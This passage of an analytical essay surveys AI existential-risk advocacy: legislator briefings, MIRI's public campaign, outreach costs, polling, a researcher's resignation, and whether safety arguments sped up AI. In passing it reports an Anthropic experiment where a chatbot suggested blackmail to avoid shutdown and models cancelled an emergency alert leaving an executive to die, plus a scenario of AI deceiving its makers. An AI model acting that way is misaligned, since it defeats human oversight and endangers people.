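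The following month Vice-President J. D. Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause. He also said he hoped Pope Leo would provide moral leadership on AI.

Vance volunteered this in public, which makes it unusually good evidence that an argument reached someone near the top of government. A story also conveys far more of the argument than a briefing note, including why the system deceives its makers. But Vance's answer was close to the reasoning that leads to extinction in the first ending. In July the administration published its AI plan, titled "Winning the Race", and there is no sign that "AI 2027" changed it.

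### ControlAI's open briefings

ControlAI, a campaign group that began in London, tells legislators at the first meeting who it is and what it wants. Since November 2024 it has been telling members of the British parliament that superintelligence could cause human extinction. ControlAI says most of them had never heard of the danger. It says it has briefed more than 300 legislators in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, as well as the British prime minister's office.

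By May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 British legislators had signed ControlAI's statement. Ninety-three of the signatories sat at Westminster and the rest in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. Fortune (2026) describes Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, as leading the campaign. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so Labour MPs who signed were asking their party to honour its own commitment.

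ControlAI asked for more in Canada, where its statement calls for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, with checks on compliance, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, reports personally briefing more than 135 members of the Canadian parliament since July 2025, for at least half an hour each. More than 40 Canadian legislators publicly support the statement. That is about three supporters for every ten members Ishual briefed, compared with roughly three signatures for every four meetings in Britain. The stronger wording probably put some people off, though the Canadian statement has been public only since June.

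ControlAI's briefings probably changed what some legislators did, since they signed a statement soon after someone explained it to them, and most had no other obvious reason to sign. ControlAI also takes credit for two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament, where its staff testified alongside Max Tegmark. This is the group's own account. Legislators had also received thousands of messages from the public, some prompted by videos that ControlAI paid for, so the briefings were not the only influence. The British government has not moved nearly as far as these legislators. When more than 70 MPs and peers asked for a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, it replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

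### Three researchers for every advocate

In 2025 a Washington advocate counted about 202 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates working on AI policy in the United States, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The count excluded government employees, including Horizon fellows in senators' offices. The advocate's own group was running out of money at the time because most AI safety funders had turned it down.

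The advocate argued that policy research does good mostly by making advocates more effective, so it is worth little when there are few advocates to use it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each researcher made every advocate 1 per cent more effective and achieved nothing else, the present 56 advocates and 202 researchers would do the work of 56 × 3.02, or about 169 unaided advocates. If the same 258 people became 179 advocates and 79 researchers, they would do the work of 179 × 1.79, or about 320. Even if the figure were higher than 1 per cent, more than half the people should be advocates as long as research works only through them.

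Defenders of the present balance say that research gives people access to policymakers. The White House wanted drafts from RAND because of its expertise, and would have been unlikely to ask a campaign group. On the numbers above, the present ratio would be right if each researcher also achieved, without an advocate's help, about two and a half times as much as an unaided advocate. Alstott may well have done so, but someone whose paper sits unread on a think tank's website has not. The advocate suggested that researchers ask themselves which officials they had spoken to that month, and whether any of them had promised to do something differently.

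Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, gave another reason for Open Philanthropy's choices. He wrote that most of its money in this area had gone into training people and establishing basic facts because it was still so unclear which dangers were worst, when they might arrive and what would help. He added that public argument was only a small part of the work needed. Some campaigners suspect that funders are motivated by fear of losing the influence they already have.

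The same advocate criticised AI safety groups that present themselves as ordinary think tanks. The advocate argued that officials who believe this have no particular reason to call the group in an AI emergency, while those who see through it have no reason to trust the group. RAND doesn't fit this argument well, because it really is an ordinary think tank and officials did call it.

More former researchers may be able to do this job than the field assumes. Ishual had been a safety scientist in Bengio's group, not a lobbyist, and reached nearly a third of Canada's parliament. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) complains that researchers around San Francisco tend to end conversations about competition between AI companies by saying that regulation is needed, as if they could not influence its contents. One draft proposal in Washington would have the government license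 independent bodies to test AI models. Some of the conditions under discussion, such as requiring these bodies to be for-profit, could exclude METR, a non-profit that already does such testing. To notice this, someone has to know what METR does and be in Washington reading the draft.

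## Reaching builders and officials through the public

Politicians take a bigger risk when they ignore many voters than when they ignore an adviser. From 2023, some people who had spent years speaking to researchers, donors and officials began speaking to the public too. They hoped that worried voters would press governments to restrain AI companies, and that the companies would also feel the pressure.

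### Why MIRI turned to voters

Until 2023, MIRI talked mainly to people who might do technical research. It changed course that year and announced the change in early 2024. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI explained that it no longer expected anyone to solve the control problem in time. Its own main research programme had "largely failed" by 2020. Outsiders had also been more receptive to the argument than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in Time was the magazine's most visited web page for a week, and Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking attendees how likely they thought doom was.

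MIRI wanted the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI. In a communications strategy from May 2024, MIRI argued that the compromises legislators normally make would weaken any AI law until it was useless. It thought they would pass a strong enough law only if they understood that everyone, including their children, would otherwise die. Public demand would help, because elected politicians want to please their constituents.

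Several people advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. It declined, partly because many other groups already were, and partly because it doubted that a mild warning could justify a worldwide shutdown. Ruthenis and Tallinn had looked for wording that sceptics would find less strange, but MIRI wrote that it wanted to shatter the Overton window rather than shift it.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, added a dissenting note to the announcement. Thiergart expected more from technical evidence aimed at government scientists, regulators and managers at AI companies than from philosophical arguments aimed at the public, at least over the following one to three years.

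### A bestseller and an evening at Harvard

The public campaign's main product was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. The book argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. It became a New York Times bestseller.

In its fundraising appeal that winter, MIRI wrote that several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. MIRI also admitted that it was too early to judge the book's effect and that the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. For 2026, MIRI planned to write less and work more through intermediaries, helping other people raise the alarm with their own audiences, because it had noticed that people listened more readily to sources they already trusted.

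*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, chaired the discussion and put counterarguments to Soares. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would kill or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

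Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. This suggests that a plain explanation is more likely to persuade the public than to persuade specialists, though ten experts are too few to show much.

The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, its median answer was about 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Nobody asked the audience again. Harris reports that people typically keep between a third and two thirds of such a change after four to six weeks. If this audience did the same, the average rise would shrink from six points to between two and four.

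### Hiring people who already have viewers

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a reprint of Washington Post reporting from April 2026, describes how AI safety groups recruited online creators. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme, brought about a dozen of them to Berkeley, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about romance novels. Fellows had to devote 60 per cent of their output during those weeks to AI's effects on society. Workplace automation counted, so a fellow could meet the requirement without mentioning extinction.

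The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects since starting a similar scheme the year before, and its application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month. ControlAI paid established channels for collaborations, one of which drew 1.6 million views. All the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 in total.

ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's popular science channel, and the episode drew 1.8 million views. Tallinn had checked and believed the argument he lent his reputation to, but Green told the Post that he took all the views on AI seriously and leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Viewers who trust Green might reasonably have taken the episode as a sign that he was more worried than that.

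Creators also have to compete for clicks. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", because of a detail he found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

The new title had some basis. Anthropic's researchers had also put models in an artificial scenario where cancelling an emergency alert would leave an executive to die, and many models cancelled it. But the researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few alternatives, and no real person was in danger. Someone who saw the title and scrolled past would have come away thinking that an AI had committed or planned a murder. People who watched got a fuller account, and far more people watched than would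 have under the accurate title.

MIRI has made the opposite choice. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, one of its writers admits that readers may be disappointed by how little the team produced over the previous six months, because it struggles to write engagingly while meeting its own standards of accuracy.

### What a dollar of attention buys

Chen and Abramovitch (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, estimated how much viewing time AI safety channels get per dollar. They multiplied each video's views by its length and the share of it that people watched, then by three ratings of their own: how influential the viewers were, how well the video conveyed its message, and how much Chen and Abramovitch agreed with that message. Good channels scored between 150 and 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. YouTube and Super Bowl advertisements each buy about 8 minutes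 per dollar before any adjustment.

The ratings account for much of that advantage. Robert Miles, who has made videos about AI safety for about ten years, had about 32 minutes of viewing per dollar before adjustment. The raters counted each of his viewers as worth 12 ordinary people because everyone they asked thought of him first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of him. That raises his figure to about 380 minutes per dollar before the other two ratings are applied.

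The data were also unreliable. One creator replied that the data undercounted his short videos by a factor of ten and overstated his costs, and that his score should be 389, not 18. Marcus Abramovitch defended the cost figure, which included the creator's unpaid time. *Rethinking the Impact of AI Safety Videos* argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. No one seems to have published a figure for the cost of a letter to a legislator or of a changed vote.

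### A film, a senator, two broadcasters and a pope

*The AI Doc* is a documentary by Daniel Roher, who investigates the risk from AI while he and his wife are expecting a baby. It played at the Sundance and SXSW festivals in early 2026. According to 4o4-ai's *MIRI Newsletter 125*, the film includes an interview with Yudkowsky, but MIRI did not help produce it. The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April. The film presents the extinction argument through a narrator who begins as a worried parent rather than an advocate.

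Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, repeats the argument that AI could cause human extinction. He appeared in a widely watched video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs a research group. In September 2026 he said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, because the people building the technology "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". He relies on the builders' admission and does not explain why a machine would resist its makers.

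Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck both signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement against superintelligence. The statement mentions lost jobs, freedom and dignity before extinction, so a signature doesn't show which of these concerned the signatory most. Bannon has long campaigned against the power of technology companies and against transhumanism, and Beck's 2023 book *Dark Future* is mostly about elites using technology to control people. Both men later endorsed a declaration with headings such as "Keeping Humans In Charge", as did Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. The Post noted that these allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

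In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which Newsweek describes as being about protecting the human person in the age of AI. That October, according to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and that granting AI systems rights could obscure human responsibility. This overlaps with the fear of losing control of AI, but the main concern is that people will hand over moral decisions, which they could do even with a perfectly obedient machine. His position still gives Catholic politicians such as Vance, who had hoped for the pope's guidance on AI, a reason to take oversight seriously.

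Allies with different worries can support the same law. Their alliance is most useful for broad measures such as independent testing, and weaker where their worries require different rules. A law that protected workers from automation might satisfy a trade union that signed the declaration, but it would do little to stop a superintelligence.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that some people developing AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Five days later, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the total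 at 169 million views, 28 times as many as an earlier safety researcher's resignation from OpenAI had received. View counts on X can include brief glances and repeat views by the same person.

According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Dario Amodei also agreed with Coxon on most points, as paddo recounts, but then set out a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

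Coxon is unlikely to have been staging a publicity stunt on Anthropic's behalf, whatever one thinks of the organised campaign that followed. He told Axios that he left two months before his stock options would have vested, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. A sceptic could still point out that frightening warnings make AI products sound powerful. In *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, the conservative writer Stauffer (2026) noted that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulation, and that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only six weeks. But Coxon had spent nearly three years at OpenAI before that, so he knew at least one of the companies well.

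The posts contained little of Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's reasoning, but they conveyed that someone inside the companies was frightened enough to leave. People close to one Senate bill credited this resignation with moving the bill forward, which is better evidence of an effect on officials than a high view count.

### How worried the public is

The share of Americans who fear extinction from AI depends heavily on how the question is asked. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* cites a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities that asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list of five. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports how many people named AI when asked to come up with their top three causes themselves. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) quotes a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults from October 2025, and Quinnipiac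 University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a poll published three weeks after Coxon resigned.

| What people answered | Share |
|---|---|
| AI is the likeliest of five causes of extinction | 4% |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes, without being prompted | 24% |
| AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

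Many people evidently agree that AI might destroy humanity when a pollster suggests it, but far fewer think of it themselves. The higher figures don't show that the belief became more common during 2026, because the questions differed. In mid-September Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported another figure. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53 per cent expected more harm, about the same as in March, so the most widely read warning so far had not visibly changed that broader judgement.

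The public's chief worry also differs from MIRI's. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing harm on their own. Eighty-six per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Forty-seven per cent wanted the companies to slow down, and 30 per cent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. A politician who followed these polls would regulate the companies but not seek the worldwide shutdown that MIRI wants.

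AI researchers are even further from MIRI's priorities. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about something already happening.

### Which warnings move people

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists concerned about AI, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

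Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect opinion. But they argue that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, whereas nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

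Wilson's much smaller experiment looks more encouraging for people who want to talk about extinction. One hundred people, 20 of them Wilson's friends and relatives, each read one of four short texts, and 79 said it had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. A story about people gradually losing control of AI scored highest, at 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3. An explanation of why AI systems might pursue goals too literally and seek power scored lowest, at 1.24. Only 25 people read each text, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment also had no control group that read something unrelated, and people who have just read a warning may feel they ought to say it worked.

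The two results are compatible, because a text about extinction can worry people even if they would choose one about their children over it. Seismic measured only relative appeal, and it asked people what would make them act instead of observing what they did. A better test would assign messages at random and count how many readers of each wrote to their representative.

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to use concerns about jobs and children to build demand for wider regulation. This strategy runs into the fidelity problem, since a parent who demands safer chatbots for teenagers may be satisfied once the company adds an age check.

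### Polarisation, falsehood and violence

Opponents of mass outreach fear that it will turn AI risk into a party issue. The clearest evidence for this is YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By 2026, 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives were. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit on AI and civil rights, told the Post that the money going to the rival camps had polarised policymakers too.

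The outreach may not have caused this. Conservatives may have followed the lead of Trump, who returned to office in 2025 with policies that favoured the industry. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute replies that AI is "the only issue" on which Bannon, Nader, Beck and Sanders are fighting for the same thing. Their alliance may be one reason conservative concern held steady instead of falling, but nobody has tested this.

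Some people in AI safety have a different objection. They fear that a mass audience will not absorb the real argument, and that if the campaign succeeds, it will do so by spreading false beliefs that happen to favour caution. Defenders answer that voters need only a simple argument: experts disagree about whether AI will kill everyone, and an unnecessary delay would do much less harm than extinction, so it is reasonable to ask the companies to wait. A campaigner can make that case honestly without describing how a takeover would happen. But the argument assumes that a delay would do fairly little harm, which someone waiting for a new medicine might dispute.

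The most serious charge is that the rhetoric leads to violence. In the spring of 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, and others in the industry blamed incendiary language from "doomers". Critics could also point to Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time, in which he said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

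Yudkowsky was describing how states might enforce a treaty. He has argued that violence by individuals would be wrong and would fail, because other companies and countries would carry on. One post by an alleged attacker does not show that the book caused the attack, and Lehane's employer would benefit if its critics spoke more softly. But a campaigner who tells millions of people that a few named companies are about to kill their children should expect a handful of them to conclude that violence is justified, and can easily explain, plainly and often, why that conclusion is wrong.

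If the movement is hostile, it may also lose its access to builders. Ruthenis had warned that political pressure would make researchers less willing to listen, although Hubinger and Amodei publicly agreed with much of Coxon's attack on their company. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher behind "AI 2027", told the Post he worries that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them.

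## Did spreading the arguments speed up AI?

A harsher criticism than Kokotajlo's is that people in AI safety helped create the AI companies, and so started the race they had warned against. Ben Landau-Taylor, who works at the consulting firm Bismarck Analysis, makes this case at length in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025). He saw no good reason to expect AGI soon, so he accused the movement of failing by its own standards, not of dooming anyone. In a 2024 Salon article, *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres goes further and finds it plausible that nobody would be racing to build AGI if not for the people who fear it.

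The charge consists of five claims, and a person could accept the first few without the rest:

1. The AI risk arguments convinced founders and investors that AGI was possible and would be powerful.
2. Without the arguments, the leading AI companies would have started later or not at all.
3. AI therefore advanced faster than it otherwise would have.
4. Faster progress was worse.
5. The people who spread the arguments could have foreseen all this.

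### Checking Landau-Taylor's history

Landau-Taylor's history is broadly right. By most accounts, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel. Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI, and FTX invested in Anthropic.

He gets several details wrong, in ways that tend to make the movement look more powerful than it was. He calls Jaan Tallinn a critical early investor in DeepMind, but Tallinn joined only in later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent. He says Open Philanthropy funded the Future of Life Institute to popularise Yudkowsky's views, and that the institute's January 2015 conference inspired OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's $1.2 million came after that conference, and the letter that followed the conference did not mention superintelligence. He also writes that the household of Holden Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei controls Anthropic, but she is one of seven founders.

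His case is stronger on recruitment. He writes that from 2015 to 2022, the heads of AI companies spoke and recruited at EA Global, effective altruism's main conference series, with the full backing of the movement's leaders. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, says its reporter routinely meets employees of top AI companies who admit, a little sheepishly, that the Harry Potter novel inspired their choice of career. Skilled staff may have sped the companies up more than the early money did, since OpenAI and Anthropic soon found much richer backers.

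### What convinced the founders

Sam Altman is the main source for the claim that the arguments convinced people AGI was worth building. In a 2023 tweet, he credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in starting OpenAI and suggested a Nobel Peace Prize for him. The suggestion was at least partly serious, because Altman added that the safest course was probably for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. Someone who believes that could see speeding up AGI's arrival as a service to humanity.

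In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, Altman gave a different motive: he wanted somebody other than Google to build AGI first. The two explanations are compatible, because nobody would worry about Google getting AGI first without already believing that AGI was possible and would matter enormously. Altman had praised Bostrom's book on the subject three months earlier. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also mentions conversations between Altman and Thiel about DeepMind's progress. If those conversations spurred Altman on, Yudkowsky's 2010 introduction contributed to OpenAI as well as DeepMind.

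The evidence is weaker for other founders. Shane Legg heard Yudkowsky speak in 2000, when Yudkowsky still wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible, so the talk promoted AGI rather than warning against it. According to Salon, Legg also wrote for Yudkowsky's early mailing list, whose stated topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity". Musk has said that as a student he already counted AI among the five things most likely to affect humanity's future. Ilya Sutskever was building neural networks with Geoffrey Hinton years before he met Altman. The arguments interested some founders in AGI and gave others a more urgent reason to work on it, but several of them would have believed in it anyway.

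### Whether the companies would have existed anyway

By Altman's account, OpenAI was nearly not founded. He told Bloomberg that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" and that people were afraid to talk to him (Dyos, 2025, *Sam Altman says he 'stalked' his OpenAI cofounder to convince him*). In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he recalls that AGI had seemed a pipe dream, that DeepMind had looked impossibly far ahead, and that for much of 2015 the decision to start OpenAI was close to a coin flip. Altman may be overstating the early doubts, as founders often do. Still, if the decision was nearly even, a small influence could have settled it, and Yudkowsky's writing may have been one.

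Other people and events may also have been necessary. OpenAI might not have started if Google had not bought DeepMind, if Musk had not fallen out with Larry Page, or if Sutskever had stayed at Google. Each could have been "critical" without being enough on its own, so Altman can be right about Yudkowsky even if Yudkowsky was only one of several causes.

Other people would have been building powerful AI even if neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had existed. In 2012 Sutskever, Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky entered a neural network called AlexNet, trained on two graphics cards made for video games, in a contest to name the objects in photographs. Its five best guesses missed the right answer about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Arguments about superintelligence played no part in that result, and large companies noticed it at once. Google bought the three researchers'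 firm in 2013 after bidding against Microsoft and Baidu. Facebook opened a laboratory the same year under Yann LeCun, who never accepted the AI risk arguments.

Google's own researchers then produced the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, and published it in 2017 as a better way to translate text. One of them, Noam Shazeer, later helped build a chatbot called Meena. Google declined to release it, and Shazeer left in 2021 to co-found Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. Character.AI did not set off a race, but its launch shows that public chatbots built on this technology were arriving without OpenAI.

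Computing was also getting cheaper. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, of the research group Epoch AI, found that the performance of graphics chips per dollar had been doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, a training run that cost $8 million in 2020 would cost $2 million in 2025 and $500,000 in 2030. If no enthusiast had paid for an experiment in 2020, an ordinary university laboratory could eventually have afforded it.

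However, OpenAI trained GPT-3 first even though Google had the transformer, the staff and a far larger budget, so a lack of money did not hold Google back. OpenAI's leaders were unusually willing to bet that larger models would keep getting better, and some of them made that bet partly for the sake of safety, which is the basis of Richard Ngo's criticism of safety research. Google would probably have made the same bet eventually for commercial reasons. The claim that the arguments sped up AI depends on how long that would have taken, which is almost entirely guesswork.

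### How many years are in dispute

Few people have estimated how much the arguments sped up AI. In online discussions among effective altruists, one person guessed that the movement had brought AGI forward by perhaps a couple of years. Another imagined that, without Yudkowsky, somebody much less concerned about safety might have taken up AGI three to five years after he did.

A rough calculation shows which assumptions an estimate of the speed-up depends on. Suppose DeepMind and OpenAI together produced half of the field's progress between 2012 and 2022, and that other laboratories would have done 70 per cent of their work if neither had existed. Without the two companies, the field would have lost 15 per cent (0.5 × 0.3) of ten years' progress, or a year and a half. If there is also an even chance that the companies would have started on time without the AI risk arguments, the expected effect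 of the arguments is half as large, or nine months.

| Share of the companies' work others would have done | Delay if neither company had existed | Expected delay without the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 months | 3 months |
| 70% | 18 months | 9 months |
| 40% | 3 years | 18 months |

All the inputs are invented, but only fairly extreme ones would give an answer of ten years. Most of the dispute is therefore over a range from a few months to about three years. Torres thinks there might have been no race at all, which is well outside that range and hard to believe given what Google, Facebook and Baidu were already spending.

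The table stops in 2022, before ChatGPT drew far more money into AI. Any speedup from ChatGPT would add to the table's figures, as would the effect of any race ChatGPT started. Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka's estimates of ChatGPT's speedup range from one to ten weeks.

### Whether faster was worse

Landau-Taylor does not accept this part of the charge. He thinks American institutions are becoming less competent, so a delay of five or ten years could leave a worse government in charge when AGI arrives. If he thought AGI was coming soon, he would want it sooner still. He points out that nobody can tell whether a delay would help without knowing both when AGI will come and how well institutions will be working then.

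The usual objection to speeding up AI is that safety researchers need the time. If AGI arrives a year early, they lose the last year before it, when the field is at its largest. By 80,000 Hours' figures for 2025, that would be more than a thousand person-years of work, at least twenty times what the whole field did in 2017. But many of those researchers joined because AI had become impressive, so fewer would probably have joined if progress had been slower.

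Christiano argues that holding back improvements lets them pile up and arrive all at once. This argument also has a weakness when applied to the whole boom, because it depends on chips getting cheaper and more plentiful at much the same rate whatever AI companies do. ChatGPT's success led companies to buy huge numbers of chips and chip makers to invest in better ones. Starting early therefore used up some easy improvements but also sped up hardware progress.

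Another defence of OpenAI is that its products made public discussion of AI less abstract. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* credits the company with reducing extinction risk mainly in this way, by releasing products that were useful but fallible. The timing fits, since hardly any legislators discussed losing control of AI before ChatGPT and many have done so since. Whether this was worth any resulting speed-up in AI depends on what legislators do about the risk.

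In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that nobody involved in launching OpenAI had done anything else of comparable importance, and that the net impact of their lives was their share in "the huge negative impact of OpenAI’s launch, plus a rounding error". Markowitz's *Will AI save us or destroy us?* reports his later remark that on the day of the launch he "realized that humanity probably wasn’t going to survive". When Musk came to a conference on the dangers of AI, Yudkowsky had hoped that powerful people would finally act sensibly.

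He complained that OpenAI had wrecked what he called a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among the people building AGI, and that it had promised to share its work with everyone. He thought nobody knew how to make a superintelligence safe, so sharing the technology widely would only increase the number of people able to cause a disaster. Any safe system would rely on careful limits, which someone with a copy could remove.

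The forum discussion *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* took up his complaint. One commenter argued that OpenAI had become a second leading laboratory, which made it harder to agree on going slowly, and had published methods that drew in many others. That commenter conceded that more laboratories would have appeared eventually. Another doubted that the cooperation would have lasted anyway. A third argued in favor of OpenAI having gone first with GPT-3. DeepMind had far greater resources, this commenter reasoned, and if it had discovered that larger language models might lead to AGI, it could have reached AGI with less warning to everyone else.

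If Yudkowsky is right that OpenAI's launch badly damaged humanity's chances, and Altman is right that Yudkowsky was critical to its founding, then Yudkowsky's influence on OpenAI did enormous harm by his own standards. He never intended it, and Altman and Musk made their own decision. But he cannot easily maintain that the publicity leading up to the launch did little harm if he thinks the launch itself did so much.

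### What worried leaders did in late 2026

Defenders of the early advocates say that somebody would have built advanced AI anyway, and that it is better for the leaders of the main companies to understand the danger than to dismiss it. Yudkowsky disagrees. He told a reporter profiling him that OpenAI's management was noticeably worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees were noticeably better, but that "None of this makes a difference", according to DT Next.

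In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks. He wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

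A company whose leaders had never heard the AI risk argument would be very unlikely to delay training for six weeks without an accident or a court order. But the delay's effect on the overall pace of AI looks tiny. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo founded, estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and its rivals did not have to wait.

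If the early arguments brought AI forward by 18 months, offsetting that would take roughly 180 to 270 delays of this kind. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which was also trying to make its own model safer, and finding a serious flaw during those six weeks could do far more good than a two-day delay.

OpenAI made a more ambitious suggestion on the same day. "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a series of agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

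They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model scores lower. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected that using the measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Christiano thinks could teach AI agents to seek power.

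So the two companies' leaders were discussing how to slow down, which Tallinn had been unable to get them to do by 2023, when he said his plan to influence companies from the inside had failed. But no agreed limit was in force by early December. Even discussing one may carry legal risk. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. An agreement would also have been easier to reach among fewer companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic both exist partly because their founders did not trust somebody else to build AGI.

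### What the advocates knew

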